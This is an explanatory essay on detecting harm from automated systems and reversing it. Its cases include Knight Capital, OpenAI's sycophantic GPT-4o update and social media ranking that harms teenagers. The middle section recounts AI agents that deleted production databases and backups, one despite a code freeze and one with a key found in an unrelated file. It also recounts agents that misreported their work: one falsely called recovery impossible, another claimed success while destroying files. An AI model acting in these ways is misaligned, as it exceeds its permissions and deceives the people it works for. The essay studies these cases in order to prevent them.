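Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router made unintended trades for 45 minutes, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC, the US markets regulator, set out these findings in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

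Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that day. A technician installed it on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 engineers had moved the counter that stopped this function once an order was complete, without retesting the function. The new code reused the flag that had once switched the old function on. When flagged orders reached the eighth server, they started the old function, which kept sending orders even after the customers' orders were complete. The router produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

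Knight had installed the new code in stages over several days. But flagged orders apparently arrived only when the exchange's programme opened, so the fault couldn't show up in the earlier stages. Releasing an update in stages helps only if the new version does its real work during the early stages.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. The emails could have warned them, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

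Once trading began, staff tried to find the fault while the router kept running. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running the old function too, and the losses grew. The rollback restored a version that had once been safe but no longer was, because the orders reaching it had changed.

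Halting the router would not have required knowing the cause. The SEC notes that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no check that compared the orders leaving it with those entering. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but exceeding it didn't trigger a halt. The router built up positions of $3.5 billion in purchases and $3.15 billion in sales, a combined average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic halt at the limit would have acted within about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

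### How OpenAI trained and tested a flattering update

Crashes and runaway orders are easy to measure if someone chooses to. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o with a fault that made its measurements look better. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered and agreed with users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

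OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

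Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main training signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.82 to 0.66. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer has the higher total, 0.75 to 0.70, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI had tested each change separately, and each looked beneficial. The combined model then did well on the company's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

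Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. A New York Times investigation, carried by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that OpenAI put several candidate versions through A/B tests. Users preferred one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said it felt off. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the company overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

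The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The Decoder, summarising the investigation, reports that the team found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. It adds that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. OpenAI writes "we decided to launch the model" without naming who made the decision.

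### Five days in April 2025

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the release |
| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | OpenAI monitors usage and feedback, and users complain publicly |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation |
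| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback is complete for free users and then for paying users |

OpenAI revised the system prompt because this was quick, but new instructions can only partly offset what a model has learned in training. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, similarly suggested that switching features on or off can't reverse trained-in flattery (The Decoder, 2025). The rollback replaced the model itself and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

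OpenAI's rollback of the April GPT-4o update may not have removed all of the model's sycophancy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). If the sycophancy began before the April update, the version OpenAI restored probably had some of it too.

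### Why an automatic rule would have kept the update

If Kayenta had been used to evaluate this release on the measurements in OpenAI's A/B test (thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use), its rule would have widened the release, because the new model apparently did at least as well as the old one on them. A larger test or a stricter confidence level would only have made the same result more certain. The people who overruled the testers applied much the same rule themselves.

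The test was also poor evidence because it counted thumbs-ups, and training had rewarded the model for responses that earn them. Following the earlier advice from medical software, to monitor a model with data that played no part in updating it, would not have solved this, because new users would probably have favoured flattery too.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone may enjoy being told that a bad plan is brilliant and regret it a month later, but a brief test records only the enjoyment. OpenAI says it watched user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend but gives no figures, so ratings may have fallen once everyone had the update. Even then, a rule triggered by falling ratings would still have allowed the launch.

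An automatic rule could have worked with a better measurement. For example, a test could ask the model to assess the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the user's own plan consistently got more praise, the rule could block the release. Such a test requires someone to anticipate the harm. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not made it part of the release process.

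Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to expert testers. It planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. In effect, people can now veto a launch despite good test scores. That seems right, but it only helps if managers accept the veto.

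### Reversing AI releases in 2026

Public complaints still prompted changes to AI products in 2026. In March, OpenAI released a revised model, GPT-5.3 Instant, after users complained that ChatGPT had become condescending and kept telling them to calm down, according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* (2026). In July, Meta halted a feature that let people generate images based on public Instagram accounts. Gulf News' *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash* reports that the feature lasted less than a week.

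But complaints are a biased signal of harm. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users protested that they had lost a friend. Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down* describes how the company soon offered GPT-4o to paying subscribers again. Within four months, complaints had led OpenAI to withdraw one version of GPT-4o for being too agreeable and to restore another whose warmth people missed. A system that rolled back whenever complaints rose would have made the same two changes without establishing whether either model was good for its users.

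OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after an earlier attempt to withdraw it. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* cites Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University, who studied nearly 1,500 posts about the first attempt. In more than a fifth of them, users explicitly called the model a companion. Withdrawing a model can therefore hurt people who depend on it, and this harm probably grows the longer a company waits.

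Restoring an old model also may not restore the old behaviour. AI products now draw on documents, memory and other software, and any of these can change separately. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current to a technician, who follows it. Going back to an earlier model would not help. An operator needs to record the version of every part and be able to restore all the parts together.

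### Agents that try to repair their own damage

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, can do damage that changing the model cannot undo. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, an online programming service, deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible and the data was permanently lost. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data.

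In this case the recovery tool worked, and the agent's report about it was wrong. If the agent had been the one deciding whether to attempt a recovery, the data might have stayed lost.

Vanlightly also describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each move command then destroyed a file. The agent listed the old folder, found it empty and reported success, although the folder would have been empty whether the files had been moved or destroyed. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it searched for the files in the new folder, which had never existed. Checking that the new folder existed before moving the files would have prevented the loss.

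Vanlightly concludes that recovery may need to rely on systems outside the agent, because the same error that causes the damage can spoil the repair. He recommends measures such as a log of every operation and backups that the agent can read but not alter.

A case from April 2026 shows why the agent should not be able to delete backups. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, said that a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a login problem. According to NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026), the agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which it guessed belonged to a test environment. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the production database and its backups.

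PocketOS still had a three-month-old full backup, and staff rebuilt later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July a similar confusion between test and production systems led Claude Opus 5 to destroy a database. The agent admitted its mistake, but backups recovered only part of the data.

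Several research groups are building better recovery tools. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that correcting an agent's reasoning does not undo what its earlier actions changed. Restoring only the environment isn't enough either. If someone had restored the Gemini user's files while the agent's notes still placed them in the new folder, the agent's next command could have gone wrong again. The paper's method returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint, discards its notes about files and settings from the abandoned attempt, and keeps general lessons. *AgentRewind* (2026) also restores the agent's working notes and environment together, and carries information from failed attempts into the next one.

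Restoring a checkpoint can undo changes to files and databases that the operator controls, but it can't unsend an email or take back a payment, so an agent has to work out what has already happened before it tries again. Suppose it orders a bank transfer and the connection drops before the bank confirms. If it repeats the order, it may pay twice, and if it does nothing, it may not have paid at all, so the safe course is to check the bank's records first.

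*UndoBench* (2026) tests this skill separately from the ability to complete a task when nothing goes wrong. It has 36 workflows and 36 faults across eight areas of business, and the faults occur before, during or after a change to an outside system. It checks both the final state and the history of actions, counting how often an agent performs an action twice, misses it or performs it exactly once. The history matters because an agent that pays twice and then gets a refund ends with the correct balance despite having made an unauthorised payment.

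## Social media recommendations and the health of teenagers

Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube use recommendation systems, software that chooses which posts, videos and accounts each user sees. Like the hypothetical pesticide distributor, these systems deliver a product, choose what each person gets without anyone approving it, and adjust every day to the responses. They already do this for billions of people. But they learn mostly from clicks and viewing time, so they won't detect that a teenager is losing sleep because of the product unless someone measures sleep.

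### How ranking learns from clicks and viewing time

When someone opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts and predicts how that person would respond to each, based on what they and similar users did before. It combines the predictions for each post into a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first. It then logs how the person responds, and the next round of training uses the log to improve the predictions.

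A simplified score might be

score = 10 × P(like) + 50 × P(share) + 0.1 × expected seconds of viewing

where P is a probability. Suppose a 15-year-old is scrolling at half past midnight. Video A has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a share and 20 expected seconds of viewing, so it scores 3.5. Video B has chances of 4% and 2% and 45 expected seconds, so it scores 5.9 and goes first. If B keeps the teenager scrolling until one, the log records a long session and the system learns to show more videos like B.

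To protect sleep, engineers could subtract from each video's score 20 times the probability that the user is still scrolling at 1 a.m. after watching it. If that probability is 10% for video A and 30% for video B, A's score falls from 3.5 to 1.5 and B's falls from 5.9 to −0.1, so the system shows A first. But someone has to choose the measure and its weight, and the change reduces the company's viewing time.

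The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) gives the best recent account of how Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, makes such choices. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could optimise for education, well-being or long-term value but commonly relied on very short experiments. An internal presentation from June 2023 described the ranking of posts for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms".

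In August 2022, another internal Meta presentation reported that 7.4% of Instagram's weekly teenage users were active at hours that would probably displace sleep for most people. Times of use don't measure how much sleep anyone lost, but they are a signal of harm that the company can use without collecting new data.

A system that learns only from engagement can also serve users' dangerous interests. Meta's internal tests in June 2019 found that Instagram recommended more minors' accounts to users who already followed some. The document describing those tests also reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for abuse, were teenagers. The ranking made these recommendations because it had learned, as designed, what those adults engaged with.

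### Why ordinary user tests miss the harm

Companies usually A/B test changes to the ranking, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update it later withdrew. A two-week test will miss a scrolling habit that takes months to form, or a depression that follows months of poor sleep.

Users also affect one another. Suppose a company hides like counts from 1% of teenagers, chosen at random. In classes of 30, about three quarters of those teenagers would have no classmate in the test, so all their classmates would still be comparing like counts. The test could show no benefit even if hiding the counts from the whole class would help a lot. Choosing whole schools at random would reduce this problem but leave far fewer independent units, as choosing whole river basins did for the pesticide distributor.

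Severe harm to a few people may barely shift an average. If a change makes 2% of teenagers lose an hour of sleep a night and doesn't affect the rest, average sleep falls by 1.2 minutes. If sleep varies between teenagers with a standard deviation of 75 minutes, the kind of test used earlier for birth weight would need about 48,000 teenagers in each group to detect that drop. If the company instead counted teenagers who sleep less than six hours, and the change raised their share from 5% to 7%, about 1,700 in each group would be enough.

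The people harmed most may quit the app, and then the company stops measuring them. Suppose 1,000 teenagers all rate their mood at 7 out of 10. The company tests a new ranking on them, which lowers the mood of 100 of them to 3, and those 100 delete the app. A survey inside the app still gives an average of 7, although the average for all 1,000 is now 6.6. To detect the drop, the company has to keep surveying everyone in the test, including those who quit.

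### Holdout groups and limits on secondary measures

A *long-running holdout group* is a small random share of users, perhaps 1%, who stay on an old version for a year or more while everyone else gets the updates. Comparing the two groups can reveal harm that develops slowly. It also measures the combined effect of many updates whose individual effects are too small to detect. This helps guard against the step-by-step decline described earlier for medical software.

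In long experiments on Google search ads, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015, *Focusing on the Long-term*) found that people who see poor ads gradually learn to ignore ads, an effect that short tests miss. As a result, Google halved the number of ads in mobile search. Google had a commercial reason to look for this effect because ads that people ignore earn little, but teenagers' lost sleep may not reduce a social media company's income.

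Holdout groups, which keep the old version, have limits too. The new version can still affect people in the holdout group through friends who use it. And if last year's feed already kept teenagers awake, comparing the new feed with last year's won't reveal that harm.

A company can also set a limit on a secondary measure, often called a guardrail. It might reject any update that raises the share of teenagers using the app late at night by more than 0.2 percentage points, even if the update improves viewing time. Starting from Meta's 7.4%, a test would need about 212,000 teenagers in each group to rule out a rise that large with the error rates used earlier. A global platform easily has that many, but a small state may not have enough for even one group. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court heard that about 195,000 people aged 13 to 17 in the state used Instagram each month in early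 2024.

The company should set the limit on late-night use relative to a fixed baseline, such as the holdout group, so that a series of small increases can't add up to a large one. This limit doesn't address bullying, eating disorders or any other harm that nobody chose to include.

### Experiments in which people leave

The simplest way to test the whole product is to pay some people to stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) studied about 1,700 American Facebook users and paid a randomly chosen group of them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left gained about an hour a day, knew less about the news and reported slightly better well-being. The improvement was about 0.09 standard deviations, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to just below the 54th.

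*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports on later, much larger experiments run before the 2020 presidential election. They had about 35,000 participants in all, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out* (2025). One group left the platform for six weeks, and the comparison group left for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and by 0.041 for those who left Instagram. Either change would move the median person to about the 52nd percentile.

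An average improvement of 0.041 standard deviations could mean that everyone felt very slightly better, or that one person in 20 improved by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large change, and the rest didn't improve at all. Allcott and colleagues found signs that some groups benefited more than others. Women under 25 seemed to account for the Instagram effect and people over 35 for the Facebook effect. But they describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs a separate test.

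These experiments enrolled adults. Participants knew whether they had quit the app, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. They also quit while their friends stayed. A teenager who quits alone may miss party invitations, but if a whole school quits, students will invite each other some other way. The benefit of quitting as a group could therefore be larger than these experiments suggest. Because participants gave up the entire app, the results can't separate the effect of ranking from that of messages, photographs or like counts.

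### The dispute over teenagers

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) comes closer to testing a whole community. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, and the study used the staggered dates for a difference-in-differences comparison, as Frank did with bats. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived. However, the students were older than most of the teenagers the court cases concern, and early Facebook had no ranked video feed.

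*The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) found much less cause for alarm. In surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. This relationship is weak and may not be causal. But the figure averages over every kind of use, so it doesn't rule out serious harm to a small minority.

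The New Mexico court heard both views. The psychologist Jean Twenge testified that population trends, studies that follow adolescents over time, and experiments in which people cut back on social media all point to harm. Zachary Ward, an expert in health statistics, analysed a 2023 survey of the state's students. He estimated that 21% of 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had one without social media, which amounts to one in ten of all children that age.

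Such an estimate depends on how well the analysis removes other differences between heavy and light users. The usual formula for the share of cases that an exposure causes is

share = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

where p is the proportion of people exposed and RR is how many times higher their risk is. If half of teenagers are heavily exposed and their risk is 1.53 times that of the others, the share is 21%. If a third of the extra risk is really due to unhappy teenagers spending more time on their phones, RR falls to about 1.35 and the share to 15%. Ward adjusted for the other factors in the survey, but a survey from a single year can't easily show which came first.

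Meta's experts, Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, testified that studies don't definitively establish that social media causes mental health harms. The judge found their approach too restrictive and noted that none of them regularly treats patients. That last point seems weak, because a psychiatrist mostly sees teenagers who are unwell and so has no comparison group. The legal test was also easier to meet than the scientific one, because under New Mexico law a cause must be a significant link to the harm but need not be the only explanation.

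The evidence indicates that these apps slightly harm adult users on average, and it makes larger harm to some teenagers plausible. The evidence on which feature is responsible is much weaker. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, quoted in Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026), expects the evidence for each feature to look weaker when researchers test them one at a time, because she thinks the combination matters most. A large platform could easily fill the 16 groups needed to test every combination of four features switched on or off.

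### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta ran a deactivation study, code-named Project Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen. It became widely known only in November 2025, through court filings by US school districts suing Meta and other platforms. According to internal documents quoted in the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves less with others (Carrier Management, 2025). The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and did not publish the result. They also allege that the company told Congress it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls (Information for Practice, *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*).

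A Meta spokesman replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed and that it had worked diligently to make its products safer, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). The objection to the method may have some merit, because a week is short and participants in any such study know that they have quit. The 2020 election experiments, which compared people who left for different lengths of time, also found a benefit, but a small one.

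Still, a flawed harm signal is a reason to run a better study. Meta's own researchers took part in one, the election experiments, but the results were not published until 2025, more than four years after the experiments ended. Meta introduced restricted accounts for teenagers in 2024, but nothing in the published accounts of Mercury suggests that Mercury led to any change in the ranking.

Mercury's problem resembles Vioxx's, but the Vioxx trial's results at least went to a regulator and appeared in a medical journal, where outsiders could challenge the favourable explanation.

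### The verdicts and settlements of 2026

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their products and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used them since childhood. Meta has to pay 70% of the award. The jurors were not unanimous, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, and both companies said they would appeal. Meta maintains that no single app can explain a teenager's mental health. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July.

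The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for misleading users about safety. In the second phase of that case, on 6 August, the judge ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance that contributed substantially to a youth mental health crisis. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment, and to change its products in the state for five years. Meta said it would appeal (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026).

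Later that month, several days into a federal trial, Meta settled with nearly all the other states. It denied their allegations, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives the total as up to $17 billion over ten years. Meta (2026) gives it as about $18 billion and also lists Texas as a participant. A federal judge approved the main settlement within two days, according to China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026).

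| For users under 18 | New Mexico order | Settlement with the other states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | At most 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram together | Two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Night | No notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., with some exceptions | The same hours for notifications, and no access from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent allows it |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Hidden, at least by default |
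| Recommendations | Meta may not recommend minors' accounts to adults, but the ranking of posts doesn't change | Users can choose a feed that isn't personalised, and parents can require it |
| Autoplay | No change | Users can turn it off, and parents can require that |
| Checks | Meta reports to the court twice a year | An independent auditor reviews compliance every year for five years |

The New Mexico limit averages three hours a day, so it mainly affects the heaviest users. The top 1% of the state's teenage Facebook users spent at least 4 hours 50 minutes a day on the site and would have to cut back by more than a third. Targeting this group makes sense if harm is concentrated among heavy users.

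The judge accepted that content recommendations, autoplay and endless scrolling contribute to harmful use, but he did not restrict them. He thought restrictions could violate constitutional protection for speech and a federal law that shields platforms, and would damage Meta while leaving its rivals unrestricted. He also rejected the state's requests to change the ranking as "vague and aspirational". He wrote that a child safety monitor would have had to decide which harms to measure and what level of each was acceptable, like a pollution inspector who also chose the pollutants and the limits.

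Choosing a harm signal and a limit in advance could meet that objection. The judge did this for one other harm, ordering Meta to improve its rate of detecting new images of child sexual abuse by at least 5% from a measured baseline. The judge could have set a similar target for late-night use, though it would still have faced the legal objections.

Measuring whether the changes work will be difficult because they apply to almost every American teenager. Florida and New Mexico are the only states missing from Meta's list, and New Mexico has its own order. If Meta does not extend the changes to Florida, teenagers there could serve as a comparison group, but anything else that changed in that one state would distort the result. Meta could have learned far more by introducing the limits in randomly chosen areas over several months. The settlement creates an independent research foundation, and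 Meta will share data with it from users who consent, though those users may differ from the rest.

Litigation continues, but fewer cases are reaching juries. On 2 November Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled with two teenagers shortly before opening statements in a second Los Angeles trial. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already settled with them, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that such settlements keep executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. This matters for detecting harm because Mercury's results became public through a lawsuit.

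### What a correction costs the owner

A company that earns money from attention loses revenue when it corrects this kind of harm, and the teenagers who would sleep better don't pay the company for that benefit. An internal Meta presentation from May 2020 used arrows to link fewer notifications to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions to less time spent.

The penalties are small beside that income. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026). Spread over ten years, $17 billion is $1.7 billion a year, or about three days of revenue. A change to the ranking that reduced revenue by 1% would cost about $2 billion a year. On those figures alone, paying the penalties would be cheaper than making the change, but a company would also have to consider further lawsuits and its reputation.

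Meta argues that teenagers who face limits on one app move to another. If so, a company that imposes limits alone loses users and does little to help teenagers. Meta has an interest in making this argument, but the New Mexico judge also found it persuasive. The states' settlement tries to address the problem by tightening some limits if rivals accept similar ones. The daily limit, for instance, would fall from two hours to one. About $5.3 billion of Meta's payment also depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting such limits and paying matching amounts.

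The settlement's auditor will check whether Meta keeps to the terms. Neither California's nor Meta's summary of the settlement mentions any duty to reverse a ranking change if teenagers' sleep or mood gets worse.

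## When a system should be trusted to halt or revise itself

When an alarm goes off, nobody yet knows whether the system is to blame, and finding out may take weeks. In the meantime the system can keep running or halt, and either choice may turn out to be a mistake. A simple rule is to compare how bad each mistake would be.

### The expected-loss rule

Let p be the probability that the system is causing the harm. If it is, each extra day of operation does harm H. If it isn't, each day of a halt wastes S, such as the value of crops lost to insects. Continuing has an expected loss of pH a day and halting has one of (1 − p)S, so the system should halt when

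pH > (1 − p)S

Suppose that one in 100 approved pesticides does serious harm at its approved dose. The distributor's test raises an alarm in 80% of seasons with such harm and in 5% of seasons without it. Out of 10,000 seasons, 100 involve harm and set off 80 alarms, while the 9,900 harmless ones set off 495. After an alarm, p is therefore 80/575, or about 14%, and halting pays if H is more than about 6.2 times S. (A false-alarm rate of 5% does not make an alarm 95% certain, though people often read it that way.)

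H must be the net harm, because a pesticide that makes people ill still protects crops from insects. Suppose it causes two extra poisonings a week, and people would pay $50,000 to avoid each one. If a week without spraying costs $10,000 in lost crops (S), then H is $90,000, or nine times S, and the system should halt. If the lost crops are worth $20,000, H is only four times S, and the system should keep spraying while people investigate. Halting and continuing break even when the lost crops are worth about $13,900.

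The answer depends heavily on how likely harm seemed before the alarm.

| Probability of harm before the alarm | Probability after it | Halt if H is more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 62 times S |
| 1% | 14% | 6.2 times S |
| 5% | 46% | 1.2 times S |
| 20% | 80% | A quarter of S |

A product with decades of safe use belongs near the top of the table, and a new substitute from a chemical family that has already poisoned people belongs near the bottom. The distributor should stop distributing the substitute at the first alarm, even if stopping is expensive.

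The same rule applies to the choice between an automatic halt and a committee decision. If the committee needs two weeks to meet, an automatic halt avoids two weeks of expected harm but causes two weeks of expected waste, so it is worth having whenever halting the system is worthwhile.

### False alarms, lasting harm and disputed values

In the example, about six out of seven halts are false alarms. The rule already allows for that, but people may disconnect the alarm after four pointless halts in a row.

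False alarms should also change the estimate of p. If the test has gone off in 5 of 20 seasons and thorough investigations found nothing each time, its false-alarm rate looks closer to 25% than 5%. An alarm then raises p only to about 3%, and H would have to be 31 times S. A second alarm in the same season raises p from 14% to 72% if the two alarms' errors are independent. But if clinics have just begun to record more cases, that change could set off both alarms, and the second would add almost no evidence.

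When harm is irreversible, H has to include all the harm that one more day of operation will eventually cause. For a pesticide that persists in soil for years, most of the harm from today's spraying may come long after a halt. A death or damage to an unborn child also can't be repaired later, whereas the distributor can compensate a farmer for a lost harvest. Stopping can do irreversible harm too, as South Africa found when malaria returned, so S also has to include later harm. The value placed on a death has to be finite, though people may object to this, because a system with an infinite H would halt at every alarm and never restart.

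Better statistics won't settle a disagreement about values. Suppose a week's halt costs $15,000 in crops. The distributor counts each poisoning as $5,000, for the clinic bill and lost wages, while residents count it as $100,000. By the distributor's figures, two extra poisonings a week cost $10,000, less than the crops, so the system would keep spraying even if the pesticide were certainly to blame. By the residents' figures, it should halt even if the chance that the pesticide is to blame is only 14%.

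The distributor usually bears much of S and little of H, so neither it nor its software should set these values alone. Farmers, farmworkers and other residents could agree on a range beforehand. If every value in the range favours a halt, the system can act at once. If only some do, a sensible default is to halt for a few days until a person decides, unless stopping would endanger lives.

### Why a revision or a restart needs more evidence

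Unlike a halt, a revision helps only if it changes the right thing. Suppose the probability p that the pesticide programme is to blame is 14%. If it is to blame, there is a 50% chance that the dose is too high, a 30% chance that the product is at fault and a 20% chance that one crew sprays carelessly. Halving the dose then has only a 7% chance of removing the cause. There is also a 7% chance that the programme goes on poisoning people while the distributor believes it has dealt with the problem. Repeated revisions can lead to bio-creep, as in medical software, where a series of individually acceptable changes can gradually make a product worse.

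A restart needs more evidence for a different reason. The distributor halts only for as long as the investigation lasts, but restarting ends the investigation. If the restart is a mistake, the harm continues until a new alarm leads to a new halt, which took 15 weeks in the first pesticide example. Call that time T, and let D be the extra time that investigators need to finish their work. Restarting early makes sense only if

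pHT < (1 − p)SD

If H is nine times S, the original halt was justified at any p above 10%. If T is 15 weeks and D is three weeks, an early restart is justified only once p falls below about 2%.

Waiting won't bring p down, because a district without spraying produces no evidence about whether spraying is safe. Investigators need a separate test. Suppose a test of patients' blood implicates the pesticide 90% of the time when it is to blame and 5% of the time when it isn't. A negative result lowers p from 14% to 1.7%, which is just enough.

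### Harm compared with what would have happened anyway

So far H has been a single number, but two programmes with the same number of deaths can differ in how many of those deaths they caused. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives an example from medicine. Without treatment, a disease kills half the people who have it. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

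| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Die because of the treatment | 0 | 10 |

A system that judged the treatments by survival would be indifferent between them, but doctors prefer the first. To express that preference, Richens and colleagues define harm by comparison with a default action, here no treatment. The harm to a patient is the amount by which the default would have left them better off, or zero if it would not have. Benefit is the reverse, and the two always add up in this way:

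value of the action − value of the default = expected benefit − expected harm

If each survival is worth 1, benefit minus harm is 0.3 − 0 for the first treatment and 0.4 − 0.1 for the second. A *harm-averse* system subtracts an extra penalty of λ times the harm from each treatment's score. When λ is 1, the second treatment's score falls from 0.8 to 0.7 and the first's stays at 0.8.

They also applied the method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using other researchers' model, fitted to randomised trials, of how symptoms respond to dose. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and setting λ to 100 lowered the best dose to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, small gains in average effect came with large increases in harm, so a somewhat lower dose could remove 90% of the harm while reducing the average effect by 2%. Harm here means only that a patient's symptoms end up worse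 than with no drug. The calculation leaves out side effects, which would probably favour an even lower dose.

Ignoring the cause of a loss can also make a system too cautious. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment for a woman named Alice and can add a guaranteed $10 to her return. An assistant designed only to avoid variable returns never does this. It shrinks or cancels her investment instead, because it treats ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. A pesticide distributor with the same flaw might stop deliveries whenever illness varied a lot, even if the illness was flu.

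Richens and colleagues prove that any objective based only on actions and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions under some changes in conditions, even if the system retrains. Their alternative requires knowledge that few systems have. A randomised trial would show 80% survival with either treatment and 50% without, but given those results, either treatment could have caused anywhere from 0 to 20 deaths per 100 patients. Similarly, the distributor's lottery can estimate the net change in illness, but counting the people whom the pesticide harmed also requires evidence about individuals, such as blood tests.

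### Disagreement about what counts as harm

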